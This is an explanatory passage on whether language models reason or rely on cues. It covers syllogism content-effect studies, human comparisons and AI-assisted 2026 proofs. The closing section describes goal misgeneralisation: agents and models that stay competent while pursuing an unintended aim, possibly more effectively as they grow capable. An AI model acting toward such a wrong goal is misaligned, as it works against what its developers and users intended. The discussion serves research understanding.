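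The clearest evidence that a cue and a sound method can coexist comes from syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. An argument is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid in traditional logic, although its conclusion is false. Psychologists use "content effect" for the tendency to judge such arguments by whether their conclusions are believable.

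Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types, with true and false conclusions. They measured

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid, plausible − accuracy on valid, implausible) + (accuracy on invalid, implausible − accuracy on invalid, plausible)]

where "plausible" means that the conclusion is true in the real world. A model that judged only by plausibility would score 1, and a model unaffected by it would score 0. The table gives the accuracy of two models in percent, followed by the content effect.

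| Type of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, chain of thought | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

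A model that followed plausibility on a share w of the arguments and applied logic perfectly to the rest would get every argument right when plausibility and logic agree, and a share 1 − w right when they conflict. Its content effect would therefore equal w. With w at 0.35, its accuracy on the conflicting arguments would be 65%. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 64% on them when it answered directly, so its results look like those of a model that uses logic about two-thirds of the time. Other mixtures could produce the same figures, but a model that relied only on plausibility could not.

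Bertolazzi and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations. They subtracted the average activations for arguments a model called invalid from the average for those it called valid to get a direction for validity, and found a direction for plausibility in the same way. The two were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding the plausibility direction to a model's activations could change its verdict on validity. Some of the similarity may reflect a general tendency to give approving answers, since "valid" and "true" are both approving. But a correction the researchers built to separate the two directions reduced the content effect and improved accuracy, so the models must have had information about validity that plausibility was partly obscuring.

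Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by studying the circuits behind these judgments. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that they found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with the model's knowledge of the world. The classical premise is too strict for cases like these, and it is more useful to measure how often, and under what conditions, the cue determines the model's answer.

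### The same effects in people

If depending on a problem's content means that a model isn't reasoning, the same may be true of people. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave people and several language models three kinds of newly written problems.

In the easiest task, people and models had to say what follows from a statement such as "puddles are bigger than seas". Both did well, and content had little effect on accuracy. Both were less accurate on syllogisms and tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions. The hardest was the Wason task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, people need to turn over the D and the 7, but many choose the D and the 3. The task is easier when the rule is realistic, for example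 that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Most of the models also did better with realistic rules, and they generally did better than the people.

People who took longer on the Wason task were more accurate. But the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, did better than chance on the realistic rules and not on the arbitrary ones, so taking more time evidently did not by itself remove the effect of content.

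Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up their bias by copying human mistakes in the training text, or by learning independently that believable conclusions are usually right. The second explanation would make believability a cue in the classical sense, and quite a useful one, since most arguments people write have conclusions they believe. Nobody has distinguished the two explanations by changing the training data.

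The human comparison suggests that people take shortcuts of this kind too, but it doesn't excuse every model failure. In the riddle study, only the models did worse on the altered versions. Matching human errors is also a low standard for a system that developers want to be more reliable than people.

Newer models may have less belief bias than people do. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Twelve of the models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The gap reached 46.9 points, but it was under 2 points for the strongest.

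The large differences are hard to interpret because Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree are invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 where they conflict. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a difference of 52 points with no influence from belief. Some of the weaker models may just have answered "incorrect" too often. The near-zero differences for the strongest models are more informative, and suggest that learning from human text does not inevitably produce content effects.

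### What rival explanations predict

A wrong answer on an altered problem has at least four possible explanations. They make different predictions about which wrong answers a model gives, whether stronger models do better, and whether a longer chain of thought helps.

| Explanation | Wrong answers | Stronger models | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learned only the cue | Follow the cue | No better on the same training data | Little help |
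| The problem is too hard | Vary | Better | Usually helps |
| The cue competes with a sound method | Often follow the cue | Better or worse, depending on which grows faster | Helps or harms, depending on which it strengthens |
| The model assumes a typing error | Follow the familiar version | Possibly worse, as recognition improves | Little help unless it settles what the user meant |

About nine in ten wrong answers to the riddles involved the predicted kind of trick, so difficulty is probably not the main explanation for those errors. Difficulty better explains the errors on the hard edits to competition problems, where most wrong answers did not match the original solution.

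The evidence on whether larger models rely more on shortcuts is contradictory. Song and colleagues say that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, while Du and colleagues report that larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa lose less accuracy on test data that differs from the training data. Both could be right, because they describe different kinds of learning. A larger model may pick up a pattern from a few examples more easily, even if the pattern is misleading, but may also have more capacity to learn a better rule from a large labelled dataset. The experiments with planted cues found no consistent effect of size, so neither survey's claim can be assumed to hold generally.

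Longer reasoning greatly reduced the content effect in syllogisms and helped with counterintuitive probability problems. A model that had learned only the cue should not have improved so much. But reasoning made several models worse on simple altered puzzles, such as the one with infertile rabbits. We would not expect this if the puzzles were too hard for the models.

Competition between a cue and a sound method can explain both results. Lampinen and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may learn a control mechanism that selects intuitive or logical answers according to the context. Competition seems the best general account, but it is the most flexible, because almost any result fits if one can decide afterwards whether the cue or the method was stronger.

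To test this account properly, researchers would have to measure in advance how well a model applies the logical method and how strongly the cue attracts the model. They could measure the first by posing the same logical problem in nonsense words, which removes any helpful or misleading cue, and the second by presenting the cue in problems whose logic gives no answer. If the account is right, these two measurements should predict how often the model errs when cue and method conflict.

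### From fragile answers to "no reasoning"

Some researchers draw a much broader conclusion from the failures. Mirzadeh and colleagues, for example, denied that the language models of 2024 could reason. The argument is roughly that logical reasoning depends on a problem's form and not its content, so a model is not reasoning if irrelevant content changes its answers, as it does in these models.

Geirhos and colleagues adapt a rule from animal psychology into a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning," which advises against crediting a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would adequately explain its results. A high score on GSM8K alone is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. But Geirhos and colleagues add that neural networks can acquire high-level abilities. Under the canon, whether a model has such an ability remains open until someone finds a result that a shortcut cannot explain.

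Results of that kind appeared in 2026. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP written by their AI systems, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs establish that, over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any polynomial in the matrix's size. That month, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds without an outside force, which the mathematician Terence Tao covers in "Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity..." (November 2026). Both results have computer-checkable versions.

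These problems had no published solution to repeat, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, regardless of its wording or tone. Surface cues do not adequately explain such a result. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are the clearer evidence because AI systems wrote them, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with AI on the fluid equations. The VP ≠ VNP proofs refute the general claim that language models cannot reason, unless "reasoning" means something that a correct and original proof does not require.

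The proofs do not show that models reason reliably. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without a checker, the model will get the whole proof right about once in 23,000 tries. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model tries again, it will need only about 1,010 steps. Real proofs are not this simple, since a bad strategy may look fine for a long time, but the example shows how a system can prove a hard theorem with a model that often makes mistakes. A chatbot answering a riddle usually has no checker.

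The 2026 proofs are also weak evidence of what the models of 2024 could do, but they make it hard to infer a lack of ability from fragile answers alone. People provide a similar counterexample. Mathematicians can reason, yet Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier research in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians got the arbitrary version of the Wason task right less than half the time.

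### Wrong rules and wrong goals

Shortcut learning resembles goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong aim. The main example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) is an agent that learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Location had served as a cue, as it did for the stars and moons, but here it guided a whole sequence of competent actions. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the system must still be able to achieve the intended goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal, whether or not it represents that goal internally. In one of the paper's examples, which is close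 to an acquired shortcut, the language model Gopher was given ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. When a new sum had no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The evidence on cues shows that correct feedback can leave a model with an unintended rule, which is one of the conditions for goal misgeneralisation, but it does not show that a model which misreads a riddle has a lasting aim. Better scores on altered puzzles would not rule out such an aim either, because a more capable system may pursue a wrong goal more effectively, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues.
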